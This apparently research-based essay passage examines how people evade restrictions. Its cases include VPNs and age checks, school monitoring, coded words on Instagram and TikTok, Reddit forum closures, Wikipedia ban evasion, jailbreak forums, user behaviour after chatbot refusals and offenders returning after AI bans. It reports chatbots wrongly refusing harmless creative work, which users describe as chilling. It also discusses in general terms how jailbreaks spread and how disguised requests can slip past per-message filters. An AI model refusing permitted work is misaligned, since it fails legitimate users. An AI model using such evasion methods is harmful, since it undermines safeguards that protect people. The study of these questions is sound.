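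Freeman-Tayler adds that research by Childnet, another charity, showed no spike in children using VPNs for the first time. But in December 2025 Baroness Benjamin told the House of Lords that Childnet had found an increase in children's use over three months, according to Parallel Parliament's *Children* (2025). Both statements could be true if children who already had a VPN began to use it more. In an Ofcom survey of parents in October 2025, 4% said their child had started using a VPN in the past three months and 3% said their child had used one more often. There are no figures from an ordinary three-month period for comparison.

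More recent surveys give higher figures. In March 2026, Ofcom found that a quarter of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the past six months. That May, BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children of the same ages for the government and found that 22% had used one in the past three months. More than half of those who had ever used one had started within the past year. Children often start using VPNs as they get older, so many of them would have started recently even without the new law.

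These children most often used a VPN to keep their activity private, and most weren't trying to evade an age check. Among current users, 43% said a parent paid for the VPN. BMG estimates that 7% of all children use one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. In Ofcom's survey, 5% had used one in the past six months for age-restricted content or features. Children may not admit this to a researcher, so the true figures could be higher.

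Adults may well account for much of the national increase. Many of them want to watch legal pornography without handing over identification. Ofcom surveyed adults who still used pornography sites but had either chosen not to prove their age or got round the check. In both groups, 96% had concerns about their personal data. One participant in a separate Ofcom study said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". Like the nurse who asks a chatbot about a fatal dose, these adults are entitled to what they want but would have to give up some privacy to prove it.

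### Moving to other sites and lying about age

Displacement, or taking the same conduct to another service, seems more common among children than using a VPN to evade checks. In BMG Research's survey, 37% of children said they had chosen a site, app or game because it had no age check, and 34% said they had chosen one because its check was easy to get round. Most of them wanted games, chat or social media rather than pornography. Ofcom found that almost half of the pornography services children visited had no checks, and that some of these had gained visitors while many sites with checks had lost them.

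The checks still seem to have reduced the total. Daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, although some of this drop may be people whose VPN hid them from the count. Ofcom also concludes that the checks put off many children who try to see pornography. The Act appears to have deterred some people and displaced others, so counting visitors only to the sites that obey it would exaggerate the deterrence.

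The clearest evidence of disguise in these surveys concerns age. BMG found that 39% of children had got round some kind of age check. Of all children, 24% had done it by pretending to be someone else or someone older, most often by giving a false date of birth. Many sites don't require proof of age, and 71% of the children who pretended found it easy.

Stronger age checks are harder to fool. Only 11% of the children who pretended to be old enough had used a parent's or relative's ID, and 6% had altered an image or disguised their appearance. Ofcom found that 5% of children had got round a highly effective check in the past year. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 39% and 5% is only a rough guide, but it fits the opening calculation, in which fewer people disguise a request when disguise takes more effort or fails more often.

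BMG also asked children who had got round a check what might make them less likely to do it again. The most common answer was a check that is harder to get round (44%), followed by worry about a permanent account ban (40%) and having their parents told (39%). Only 12% said nothing would stop them. The answers about bans and parents give some support for penalties. But the children were predicting their own behaviour, and BMG didn't ask whether the threat of a ban would make them hide their next attempt more carefully. A child whose account is banned can also move to a site without checks.

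### What monitored students leave out

With monitoring software, students can still write and search, but they know that an adult may see what they do. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 60% of students said they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because of monitoring (THE Journal, *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression*, 2021). A year later, about half agreed with a similar statement, and about 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for online (Education Week, 2022).

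These answers measure self-censorship but don't show what the students left out, which could be a cruel joke about a classmate, an unpopular opinion or a suicidal thought. Schools would count some of these omissions as a success. Being careful about searches can also be sensible on a shared or borrowed laptop. The 2022 figures came from only 400 students, so the fall from 60% to about half may be partly due to chance.

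In the same survey, 13% of students at monitored schools said the software had revealed that they, or another student they knew, were LGBTQ. Students who have heard of such a case may avoid searching for advice on sexuality, and schools can't detect this avoidance by monitoring searches.

Monitoring can still help find students in danger even if it makes some of them censor themselves. Without the software, no adult would have read most of their messages. Suppose 20 students in a school would write about suicide on their laptops if nobody were watching. If monitoring deters 10 of them from writing and detects 8 of the others, the school learns of 8 students instead of none.

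Staying silent harms the 10 students if they would otherwise have sought help. One might have emailed a friend or looked up a crisis line. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) describes students who avoid expressing their feelings online and avoid resources that could help them. If five of the 10 would have got help that way, the school has to weigh five lost chances to get help against eight new ones. Nobody has measured either number. A chatbot is closer to the crisis line because it can respond to what a user confides even if no employee reads it.

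Students can also move their conversations to another device. In 2021, 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices, but only 16% reported it on students' personal devices. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out in Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) that students who can afford their own device can keep their messages private. The software therefore captures most of what poorer students write and much less of what richer students write. A school could mistake this gap in monitoring for a difference in behaviour.

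None of these surveys asked whether students disguise what they write, and we don't know how many do. A student might write about suicide as a story, or use a coded word that the software doesn't recognise, as people do on social media. In both cases the software would still receive a message, but a misleading one.

### Discipline, police and false alarms

Schools usually present monitoring as a safety measure, and families mostly support it for that purpose. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2022 survey, about eight in ten parents and students were comfortable with monitoring to prevent violence, and about seven in ten with monitoring to find students in a mental health crisis. Only 29% of students thought it unfair for schools to monitor the devices they provide.

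In practice, schools also use monitoring software to punish students. Of 897 teachers whose schools monitored students, 78% said the software had flagged students for breaking disciplinary rules, and 54% said it had led the school to refer students to a counsellor, therapist or social worker. These figures count teachers who knew of at least one such case, not alerts, so they show that both uses are common but not that most alerts end in discipline.

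The people who handle alerts are often unprepared. About two-thirds of the teachers had to follow up on at least one kind of alert, but only 31% had received guidance on using the system. Where monitoring continued after school hours, 37% said an outside public safety body, such as the police, was responsible for following up. A student may therefore be visited by a police officer after an alert at night, when a counsellor would have spoken to them in the morning.

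In 2022, 44% of teachers at monitored schools knew of police contacting a student because of something the software had flagged, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). CDT's *Hand in hand*, based on surveys of 1,030 students and 806 teachers in the summer of 2025, found that trouble at school and police contact remained common but had levelled off or fallen slightly. By then, 89% of teachers said their school monitored students, about the same as in 2022.

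Some of the alerts are mistakes. *Hand in hand* cites an August 2025 Associated Press investigation by Sharon Lurye, which reported that students had been called to the office and even arrested because of false alarms. *Hand in hand* also cites a lawsuit by Kansas students over their district's digital surveillance. Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* describes schools wrongly profiling or disciplining students over what they did online.

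When a student is arrested for a violent joke, the student and their friends learn not to write jokes on a school laptop. This is similar to the case of an overdose witness who calls an ambulance and ends up in jail. But students can't easily find out what will trigger an alert. Fewer than half of those who signed a form for a school device remembered it including information on how the school would track them. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group, has sued a Texas school district to make it disclose more about its monitoring. Lightspeed, which sells monitoring software, says the Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools to monitor activity on their devices.

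### When an alert can help

Even with these problems, a school may have good reason to keep monitoring. 54% of teachers knew of a referral to a counsellor or similar professional, which could help a student who had told nobody. The surveys don't follow these students, so they can't show how many were in danger or whether the referral helped. But a false alarm does much less harm if it leads to a short, kind conversation than if it leads to an arrest, so a school that responds with conversations can accept more false alarms.

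Penalties may also work where one student is clearly hurting another. In the 2025 survey, 80% of students thought criminal penalties would be effective in preventing students from sharing fake sexual images of real people. The figures were 77% for expulsion, 75% for telling parents, 65% for counselling and 46% for detention. These are opinions about other people's behaviour, but they suggest that students take severe penalties seriously. Students also rated telling parents almost as highly as expulsion, although it does far less damage to a student's education.

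A school can separate these two purposes by deciding who reads an alert. In 2022, 68% of students were comfortable with school counsellors reviewing their online activity, compared with 50% for the police and 35% for employees of the monitoring company. If alerts about self-harm went only to a counsellor who had no power to punish, a student would have less reason to stay silent. The school would have to explain this arrangement in advance and then keep to it, as a doctor does after promising a teenager confidentiality.

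The software can also read chatbot conversations, because it can read whatever is on a school laptop's screen. A student who confides in ChatGPT on a school laptop may have to consider both OpenAI's rules and the school's. OpenAI has decided not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but that would do little to reassure a student whose school sends its night-time alerts to the police.

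## Coded words and new accounts after social media bans

The surveys of schoolchildren didn't collect what the pupils wrote, so they reveal little about disguise. Many social media posts are public, so researchers can compare what people wrote before and after a platform imposed restrictions. The results seem to conflict. When Instagram blocked certain words, users respelled them and kept posting, but when Reddit closed whole forums, members who stayed on the site used far fewer hateful words.

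### Misspelled hashtags on Instagram

Some people with eating disorders use social media to encourage one another to stay ill. On Instagram they found each other through hashtags such as #thinspo (short for "thinspiration"). Instagram blocked searches for some of these tags and put warnings on others.

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, searched 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 for altered versions of 17 restricted tags, such as #thyghgapp for "thigh gap". Each tag had about 40 variants on average, and the spellings became more elaborate over time.

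The variants attracted 15% to 30% more likes and comments than the original tags. Posts with the variants also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to sources of help.

This is good evidence that people disguise their words to get past a block, but it is weaker evidence that the block made anyone more ill. Suppose 100 people post under a tag and 20 of them are severely ill. If the block drives away 60 of the others, the severely ill go from 20% of the group to 50%, although nobody's condition has changed. The people who remain are also the keenest, so they may give more likes. Without a similar community that Instagram didn't block, we can't separate this change in who posts from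 real harm.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), a follow-up covering more than two million Instagram posts, found that newcomers who used more distorted spellings tended to stay active longer, and that posts with those spellings got more likes. The distorted spellings may have become a sign of belonging, which would give people a reason to use them even after Instagram stopped looking for the original word.

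The restrictions in these studies applied to tags, and a user who tried a blocked tag lost only the chance to reach people through it. Blocking a tag, like filtering spam, is closer to a chatbot's refusal than to a ban.

### Coded words on TikTok

TikTok can remove a video, record a violation against its creator or quietly show the creator's posts to fewer people, which users call shadowbanning. Many creators respond with "algospeak", changing or replacing words they expect moderation software to catch, such as writing "le$bean" for "lesbian". Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed 19 TikTok creators who did this and found that they wanted to avoid unjust penalties for posts about harmless subjects. Because the study recruited only creators who already used algospeak, it can't show how common the practice is.

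Professional journalists also alter words to avoid being flagged. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team now puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words, but avoids substitute words because many viewers wouldn't understand them.

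People trying to recover from an eating disorder may also disguise their words. TikTok blocks the tag #ana, a nickname for anorexia, and directs users to mental health resources. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) counted misspelled tags that avoid such blocks and the ordinary tags that appeared beside them. Of 61 uses of #anarecovry, 55 came with #recovery, as did 69 of 138 uses of #edrecocery. Some of these users may have added #recovery to hide a different purpose. But if most were sincere, people who wanted to get better were learning from TikTok's rules to avoid the tags that lead to help.

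Creators also have to guess what the rules are. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* studied captions in more than 200,000 Chinese-language film summaries from 96 YouTube channels, most of them also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It describes the creators as altering words to get past moderation "as they perceive it". A creator who thinks the rules are stricter than they are will disguise words that no filter would have caught.

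Coded words are also common in harmful material. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos that Douyin and a rival, Kwai, had recommended to teenagers. At least 11% used coded terms in their titles, captions or speech. The true share could be much higher, because researchers can only count the codes they recognise.

Some codes use pictures rather than words that a platform could block. In videos that promote eating disorders, pictures of deer and fawns can stand for frailty, according to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026). The word "accountability" beside such a picture invites viewers to post their height and weight. TikTok could hardly ban the pictures or the word without removing many innocent videos.

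Journalists, lesbians and people in recovery all use altered spellings, so using one reveals little about what a writer wants, much like a chatbot user's claimed profession. TikTok's penalties may have made altered spellings even less informative by giving harmless creators a reason to learn them.

### Reddit's closure of hateful forums

The strongest evidence that bans can work comes from Reddit, which is made up of forums called subreddits. In 2015 it closed several for harassment. One was r/fatpeoplehate, where people ridiculed photographs of overweight people, which had more than 150,000 subscribers. Another, devoted to racist abuse of Black Americans, had over 20,000. Reddit did not ban everyone who had used these forums, so researchers could see how the members behaved elsewhere on the site.

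Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, followed 22,211 people who had posted in r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 who had posted in the racist forum. They paired each one with a user who had never posted there but had posted in related forums. The paired accounts were similar in age, number of posts and scores from other users' votes.

To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to find the 100 words most distinctive of each closed forum, then kept only those that people mostly used in a hateful way. They compared the change among members with the change among the paired users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

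Before the closure, members used many more hate words than the users they were paired with. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum. With the unedited word lists, it shrank by 82% and 59%. About 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting altogether, compared with 10% of their paired users. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%.

The members who stayed moved into hundreds of other subreddits, but hate speech there did not rise significantly. Some tried to rebuild their forum under names such as r/fatpeoplehate2. Reddit closed many of these copies before they could grow, and the others died out within weeks.

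However, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that part of the fall in hate speech is automatic. The earlier study counted posts inside the forums before they closed. Suppose someone writes half their posts in a hateful forum, where 10% contain a slur, and half elsewhere, where 2% do, so 6% of all their posts contain a slur. If the forum closes and all their posts go elsewhere, the figure drops to 2%, a fall of two-thirds. Other Reddit users still benefit, even though the person writes exactly as they always did outside the forum.

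Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem by counting only comments outside the closed forums. They studied June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at once, again without banning their users. They compared roughly 189,000 people who had commented in the larger closed forums with other Reddit users. After the closure, these people used about 20% fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit. Most of the fall remained when the researchers compared these people with others in the same discussions, so moving to politer forums doesn't fully explain it.

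Former members did not regroup either. They replied to each other more often for about a week, perhaps to discuss the closure, but the increase did not last. The most active of them later commented more on the rest of Reddit than before.

Some users may have switched to coded slurs without being detected, since the word list included common respellings but would have missed newly invented terms. Di Lizia and Shevchenko doubt that many people switched, because a scattered group would struggle to agree on a new vocabulary after a sudden ban. They think it more likely that habits from the closed forums gradually wore off, since the fall took about ten weeks to level out. But the fall would also be gradual if people slowly picked up new code words, so coded words may account for some of the 20% fall.

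Cima and colleagues (2024) studied the same closures in *The Great Ban*, using 16 million comments by 17,000 users over 14 months. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became far more toxic than before. Some people's language would have worsened anyway over such a turbulent year. Still, if the aim is to prevent violence, the few users who became more toxic could matter more than the slight average improvement.

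### Communities that moved to their own sites

Reddit's figures don't cover what people did after they left. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a rival site with a forum of the same name, and concluded that the closures probably had not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two Reddit communities that set up their own websites. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved after Reddit stopped most of its users from posting in February 2020. r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, moved after Reddit banned it in November 2017. The study covers more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

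Both communities shrank after they moved from Reddit to new sites. Daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, and both attracted fewer newcomers. The average remaining user posted more each day, but the move does not seem to have made people more committed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites, 8,651 for The_Donald and 286 for Incels. These people had already posted much more than other members while on Reddit, and after the move their own posting typically fell by about 43% for The_Donald and 31% for Incels.

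The_Donald's users became more hostile in posts that mentioned the group's favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists. Software rated about 3% of these posts as highly toxic, up from about 2%. Incels showed no clear change on this measure. The rise for The_Donald might reflect the people who chose to move, looser rules on the new site or the politics of an election year.

The drop in posts probably outweighed the rise in hostility. If posts about these targets fell by 55%, as posts overall did, and the highly toxic share rose by 42%, the number of highly toxic posts fell by about a third (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). Fewer people would then have seen such posts. But one person is enough to carry out an attack, and we can't tell from a count of posts whether anyone who remained had become more dangerous.

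The two new websites were public, so researchers and the police could still read them. If the members had scattered into private channels on an app such as Telegram, they would have been much harder to follow.

### Banned Wikipedia editors who return

Closing a forum leaves its members' accounts open, but chatbot companies usually ban the account. A banned person can come back under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Wikipedia has the best data on people returning after bans because its edits are public and its moderators keep records of people who use several accounts.

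Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, started with 18,707 groups of accounts. Moderators had traced each group to one person or organisation. Within each group, the researchers paired a banned account with the next account created after the ban, if no other account in the group was banned in between. They kept only the first pair from each group, which left 8,551 pairs.

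They then compared the evaders' original accounts with accounts that Wikipedia banned at about the same time but whose owners were not known to have returned. The future evaders were harder to spot from the start. Their accounts typically lasted 18 days before the ban, compared with four hours for the others, and made 15 edits instead of three. They also swore less and chose less offensive usernames. This suggests that many of the people who come back were already careful before the ban, so the ban doesn't fully explain their disguise.

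Half of the evaders created their new account within about five days. The new account typically lasted three and a half days, though they made more edits per day. On average they swore about as much as before, so most did not become noticeably more restrained after being caught.

But 32% of the new accounts lasted longer than the ones they replaced. These more successful evaders swore slightly less than they had before the ban and chose usernames less like their old ones. They also returned to the same pages more often than the unsuccessful evaders. We would expect this change in manner if a ban teaches some people to hide, but the restrained accounts may simply have taken longer to find.

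Niverthi and colleagues trained a model to link new Wikipedia accounts to banned ones by comparing the pages they edited and the language they used. After three edits, it could tell a banned user's new account from a harmless one 85% of the time when shown one of each. When Wikipedia banned a second account and the model had about 50 earlier accounts to choose from, the right one was among its top five guesses in 99% of cases.

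These results are impressive, but the model learned only from evaders whom moderators had caught, and the most skilful evaders may look different. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit figures suggesting that the site's moderators identify only about 10% of evaders.

Even an accurate model would produce many false alarms, because most new accounts are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 new accounts belong to evaders, and moderators set the model to catch 67 of them. A model with this level of accuracy would also flag roughly 1,500 harmless accounts, so fewer than one in 20 flagged accounts would belong to an evader. Niverthi and colleagues rightly say that such tools should support human moderators and not be grounds for a penalty on their own.

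An AI company has far more text from each user than Wikipedia does, which might make it easier to match new accounts to banned users. But the company would have to compare every new customer's private conversations with those of people it had banned. Users who knew this might become less candid, even if they had never broken a rule.

### Why closing a forum worked better than blocking a word

Instagram users could get around a blocked term by changing a letter or two. Their group was still there, and members could find the new spelling in each other's posts. Rebuilding a closed forum is much harder, because thousands of people have to learn where to go and decide the move is worth the trouble. Reddit also kept closing copies of the forums it had banned. Most casual members gave up, and the committed ones who moved had fewer people to talk to.

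People went to r/fatpeoplehate largely for an audience that would laugh at their posts. The same is true of many people who lose an account. Niverthi and colleagues cite research by Ali and colleagues, which found that people banned from Twitter who moved to Gab, a site with looser rules, became more active there but lost much of their audience.

Unlike a member of a Reddit forum, a chatbot user has no audience to lose. Someone who wants instructions for a poison needs only one answer and can ask for it just as well from a new account. A ban therefore lacks one of the main advantages of closing forums on Reddit. People who gather to share ways around the rules, such as the members of the jailbreak forum that Reddit closed, are an exception because they do have an audience.

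An audience also limits how far people can disguise what they write. In tests with language models, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) found in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that heavier disguise was harder to detect but also harder to understand. Instagram users needed a spelling that strangers could recognise, but a chatbot user can invent a private code and explain it at the start of the conversation. The explanation stays in the transcript, where a monitor that reads the whole conversation could find it, though a filter that checks one message at a time would miss it.

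Bans on chatbot users can still do some good by delaying their return. On Wikipedia, half of the known evaders took more than about five days to come back. A ban may also separate a user from a chatbot that has been encouraging violent thoughts, as closing a forum separates its members from one another. Both benefits end when the person returns or switches to another chatbot.

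## Jailbreak forums and users who learn to disguise requests

People who trade jailbreaks have an audience, and many enjoy it. They post their work publicly and are willing to explain why they do it, so researchers can study them fairly easily. Someone who disguises a single request and tells nobody leaves a trace only in the chat logs, and researchers mostly learn about professional criminals when a company catches them.

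### Why people try to get past the rules

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included PhD students, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did the inventory at a weed farm.

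Most of them tested models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some did it for a living, and others hoped it would bring them a job or attention on social media. Many also worried about harm. One wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could break the safeguards immediately, so that nobody would believe OpenAI had the technology under control. Inie and colleagues call these people red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to make it fail so that someone can fix the fault.

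All the participants said they meant no harm. But few people would confess a crime to an interviewer, and the researchers deliberately sought people who share their results openly, so the study provides little evidence about criminals.

Some participants played games such as trying to get a recipe for methamphetamine or ideas for crimes to commit, and one set friends and family the same challenge. A reviewer who saw only the transcript would struggle to tell the methamphetamine game from a real attempt to make the drug.

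Other people just want to finish a piece of work. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied Reddit discussions among people who use AI tools for writing and art. Some discussed jailbreaks as a way around blocks on harmless requests. Fantasy and horror writers complained that the tools treated their scenes as dangerous, and people working on romance or art complained that the tools treated their work as sexual. Others wanted pornography, hate speech or material for scams, and the tools generally stopped them.

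A few enthusiasts seem to do most of the sustained work of refining jailbreaks. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that 803 accounts had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these accounts, 79% shared only one jailbreak, and just 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Reddit's main jailbreak forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members, but the jailbreaks collected there came from only 183 accounts. Shen and colleagues also note that jailbreaks were turning up in underground criminal services built on public chatbots.

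One person can invent a disguise that thousands of others copy with very little effort. Even if penalties persuaded nearly everyone to stop inventing jailbreaks, the few who continued could still supply everyone else with them.

### Reddit closes its jailbreak forum

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had grown to more than 229,000 users. That month Reddit closed it without warning, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. The notice cited only Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. At about the same time, the social network X announced terms that would forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026 and let the company close violators' accounts.

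Within hours, former members were filling Discord servers, group chats that often require an invitation. Some moved their collections to decentralised platforms, which no single company can shut down. Nobody has published a count of how many members moved and how many lost interest.

Discord and websites that collect prompts were already important sources of jailbreaks before Reddit closed one outlet. Of the jailbreaks tracked in *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9% had appeared first on Discord. The websites had supplied most of Shen and colleagues' new examples since September 2023.

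Some jailbreakers want an audience, as the members of r/fatpeoplehate did, but most readers of a jailbreak forum probably just want a prompt that works, which they can copy from anywhere. The closure may have put off casual users, since a large public forum is much easier to find than a private chat. It probably didn't stop anyone who already knew where else to look.

AI companies could read the forum as well. Inie and colleagues describe model developers using public collections of jailbreaks to find gaps in their safeguards. When Shen and colleagues tested their collection on a version of ChatGPT from November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than a tenth of the time. OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed, so we can't tell whether public sharing helped. Company staff can also join Discord servers, as the researchers did, but they have to find the servers first.

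### What users do after a refusal

The most direct evidence about ordinary users comes from Kireyev's (2026) study, in *RAW*, of about 354,000 real conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared such conversations to estimate how a refusal changes what the user does next.

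Kireyev had precise enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

An AI model then sorted 3,046 messages that users had sent after a refusal. Of the messages that weren't blank, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics. Only 6.5% of messages sent after an answer used such tactics.

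This is good evidence that some people try to get around refusals, but the size of the gap is less certain. Kireyev did not match the two sets of messages for content, and people who get refusals tend to ask for riskier things in the first place. The 20% also includes people who threatened or pressured the model without hiding anything.

The 58% is even harder to interpret because it includes both honest clarification and disguise. Researchers can't tell from the logs whether a user who adds that she is a nurse on duty is telling the truth or is a poisoner making the same claim.

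Most people who met a refusal did not retry the request or attempt a jailbreak. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that about 31% of users would have sent another message if the model had answered, but only 21% did so after a refusal. If the overall percentages held for this model, 79 of every 100 refused conversations ended there, 12 continued with a repeated or reworded request, and 4 with a jailbreak attempt.

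Some of those 79 users may not have given up, because a user who opens a new chat and tries again counts as having stopped. Many people evidently asked for the same thing more than once. In the three largest sets of WildChat conversations, both requests came from the same internet address in about four-fifths of the matched pairs of near-identical requests.

Some users persisted without disguising their requests. In one group of users of the older GPT-3.5, many had the model try again without changing the request, and a spot check found that this often worked.

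A penalty would discourage that kind of open persistence. Suppose, as in the opening calculation, that the company catches 60% of candid requests and 20% of disguised ones. If each attempt is independent, a user who makes up to three candid attempts gets an answer 78% of the time, almost as often as with one disguised attempt (80%). Without a penalty, the user has little reason to disguise the request. But the candid attempts average 1.2 refusals, compared with 0.2 for the disguised one. If every refusal puts a strike on the account, the user has a much stronger reason to disguise the request, or to drop it.

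This is an inference, because Kireyev measured refusals, and no public study seems to have isolated how a warning, suspension or ban affects an AI user's later requests. The people in these collections are also unusual. Kireyev describes them as leaning towards enthusiasts and testers, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that many of the LMSYS prompts followed by praise for the model were jailbreak attempts. Refusals were rare, at about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, so many users may never have received one.

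An AI company could adapt Kireyev's method to penalties. Two very similar conversations will sometimes fall on opposite sides of a classifier's threshold, so only one of the users will get a warning. Comparing what the two write over the following month would be a reasonable test, and the company wouldn't have to choose at random whom to warn.

### Users who stop trying

Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago come closest to describing how AI users react to warnings. They read 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about six tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and the image generator Midjourney. One user of ChatGPT's image tool had received many warnings over harmless requests. The user described thinking of an idea, then "becoming afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not trying anything", and eventually stopped using the tool.

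This comment is a clear example of a chilling effect, in which people avoid harmless conduct because they fear a penalty. But it is only one comment, and the study did not count how many people felt this way. People who post about moderation are also more likely to have had a bad experience. The study also quotes some users who were glad of the restrictions.

Other comments suggest how the fear grows. One user complained that every bad request added to a hidden count towards a ban, and that nobody would publish the list of forbidden words. Another described redoing a message ten times to find out which words had triggered the filter. Someone who believes in the hidden count can't safely test the limits this way, and so can't learn where they are. A third user said it took five months to recover an account that OpenAI had closed over an innocent mistake.

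The companies' policies did little to correct such beliefs. Gao and colleagues also read the policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024. Only five linked account restrictions specifically to the content people generate, only three mentioned warnings, and only five clearly explained how to appeal without going to court.

Even without penalties, a chatbot can make people feel watched, which gives them a reason to say less next time. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people who used chatbots for mental health support. Some felt insulted and under surveillance when the chatbot mistook an ordinary remark for a dangerous one. One person had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot told them to see a doctor.

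### Banned groups that come back

Companies know more about organised offenders than about ordinary users because they investigate the offenders one group at a time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had acted against more than 40 networks since February 2024. It describes several that returned, but doesn't give the share that did.

"Stop News" is a Russian operation that posts propaganda on websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, and it later came back with new ChatGPT accounts. Generating images had been its most distinctive habit, but it now asked for far fewer of them and used other companies' tools to make videos. VIGINUM, a French government agency, also noticed that the use of AI-generated images had dropped sharply after OpenAI and Meta published their reports.

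The group seems to have learned from losing its accounts, but it could have learned as much from reading the reports, which were public. Some of the image-making may also have moved to another service, where OpenAI couldn't see it.

OpenAI says scam centres also very often try to start again after a ban, with some changes that are probably meant to avoid detection. Some scammers removed long dashes from their messages because people online had come to see the dashes as a sign of AI writing. They did so to fool victims, so this doesn't show whether they hid their purpose from ChatGPT.

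Offenders also change services. OpenAI shut down an influence operation in 2024, and Anthropic later exposed another one linked to the same group. Many groups turn to other services before they are banned, so a ban from one company takes away only one of their tools. For example, a cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for fraudulent emails and malicious software while looking into what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

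It is less clear how often offenders pose as legitimate professionals to get help from a chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who posed as lawyers and American officials. They offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams, and used ChatGPT to write in a lawyer's style and to make a fake bar association card. They deceived their victims, but nothing in the account shows that they told ChatGPT they were lawyers, or that it would have refused to help if they hadn't.

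The malware developers in the 2025 report came closer to disguising their requests. ChatGPT refused their openly malicious requests, so they mostly made ordinary-looking ones that left out the purpose. They did this in response to refusals, before OpenAI banned them.

### Offenders who told ChatGPT what they did

Other offenders were open about their work. Some workers in the Cambodian scam centres asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". People at a centre in Myanmar asked about the criminal penalties for running online scams, and also used ChatGPT to write work schedules and assign dormitory beds.

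A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned from these reports of a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

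If OpenAI had closed the account after the first request, it would probably have missed the later reports. By refusing instead, the company withheld its help and kept the user talking. But this didn't stop the campaign, and knowing about an attack on someone's reputation is a poor substitute for preventing it. OpenAI eventually banned the account.

### Open-weight models

The same user described running AI models locally, especially Chinese ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model this way has no account to lose.

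People who run a private copy of an open model may not need to disguise their requests. Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, an early open model, answered about 86% of their test questions about things OpenAI's rules forbid, without any jailbreak. Dolly is now very old, and developers train many newer open models to refuse, but a user can keep trying on a private copy without a penalty.

This should draw away the people who most fear a ban, yet some who could easily leave have stayed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts for covert campaigns. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so both groups used VPNs to reach it, even though they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI says it doesn't know why. They may have thought ChatGPT wrote better English, or they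 may have been used to it.

These were organised groups, and the cases don't show how many ordinary users switch after a refusal or a ban. A novelist who keeps being wrongly refused has good reason to try an open-weight model. A person in despair who doesn't want a stranger to read the conversation also has good reason to try one, although a private copy of the model can't alert anyone if the danger becomes serious.

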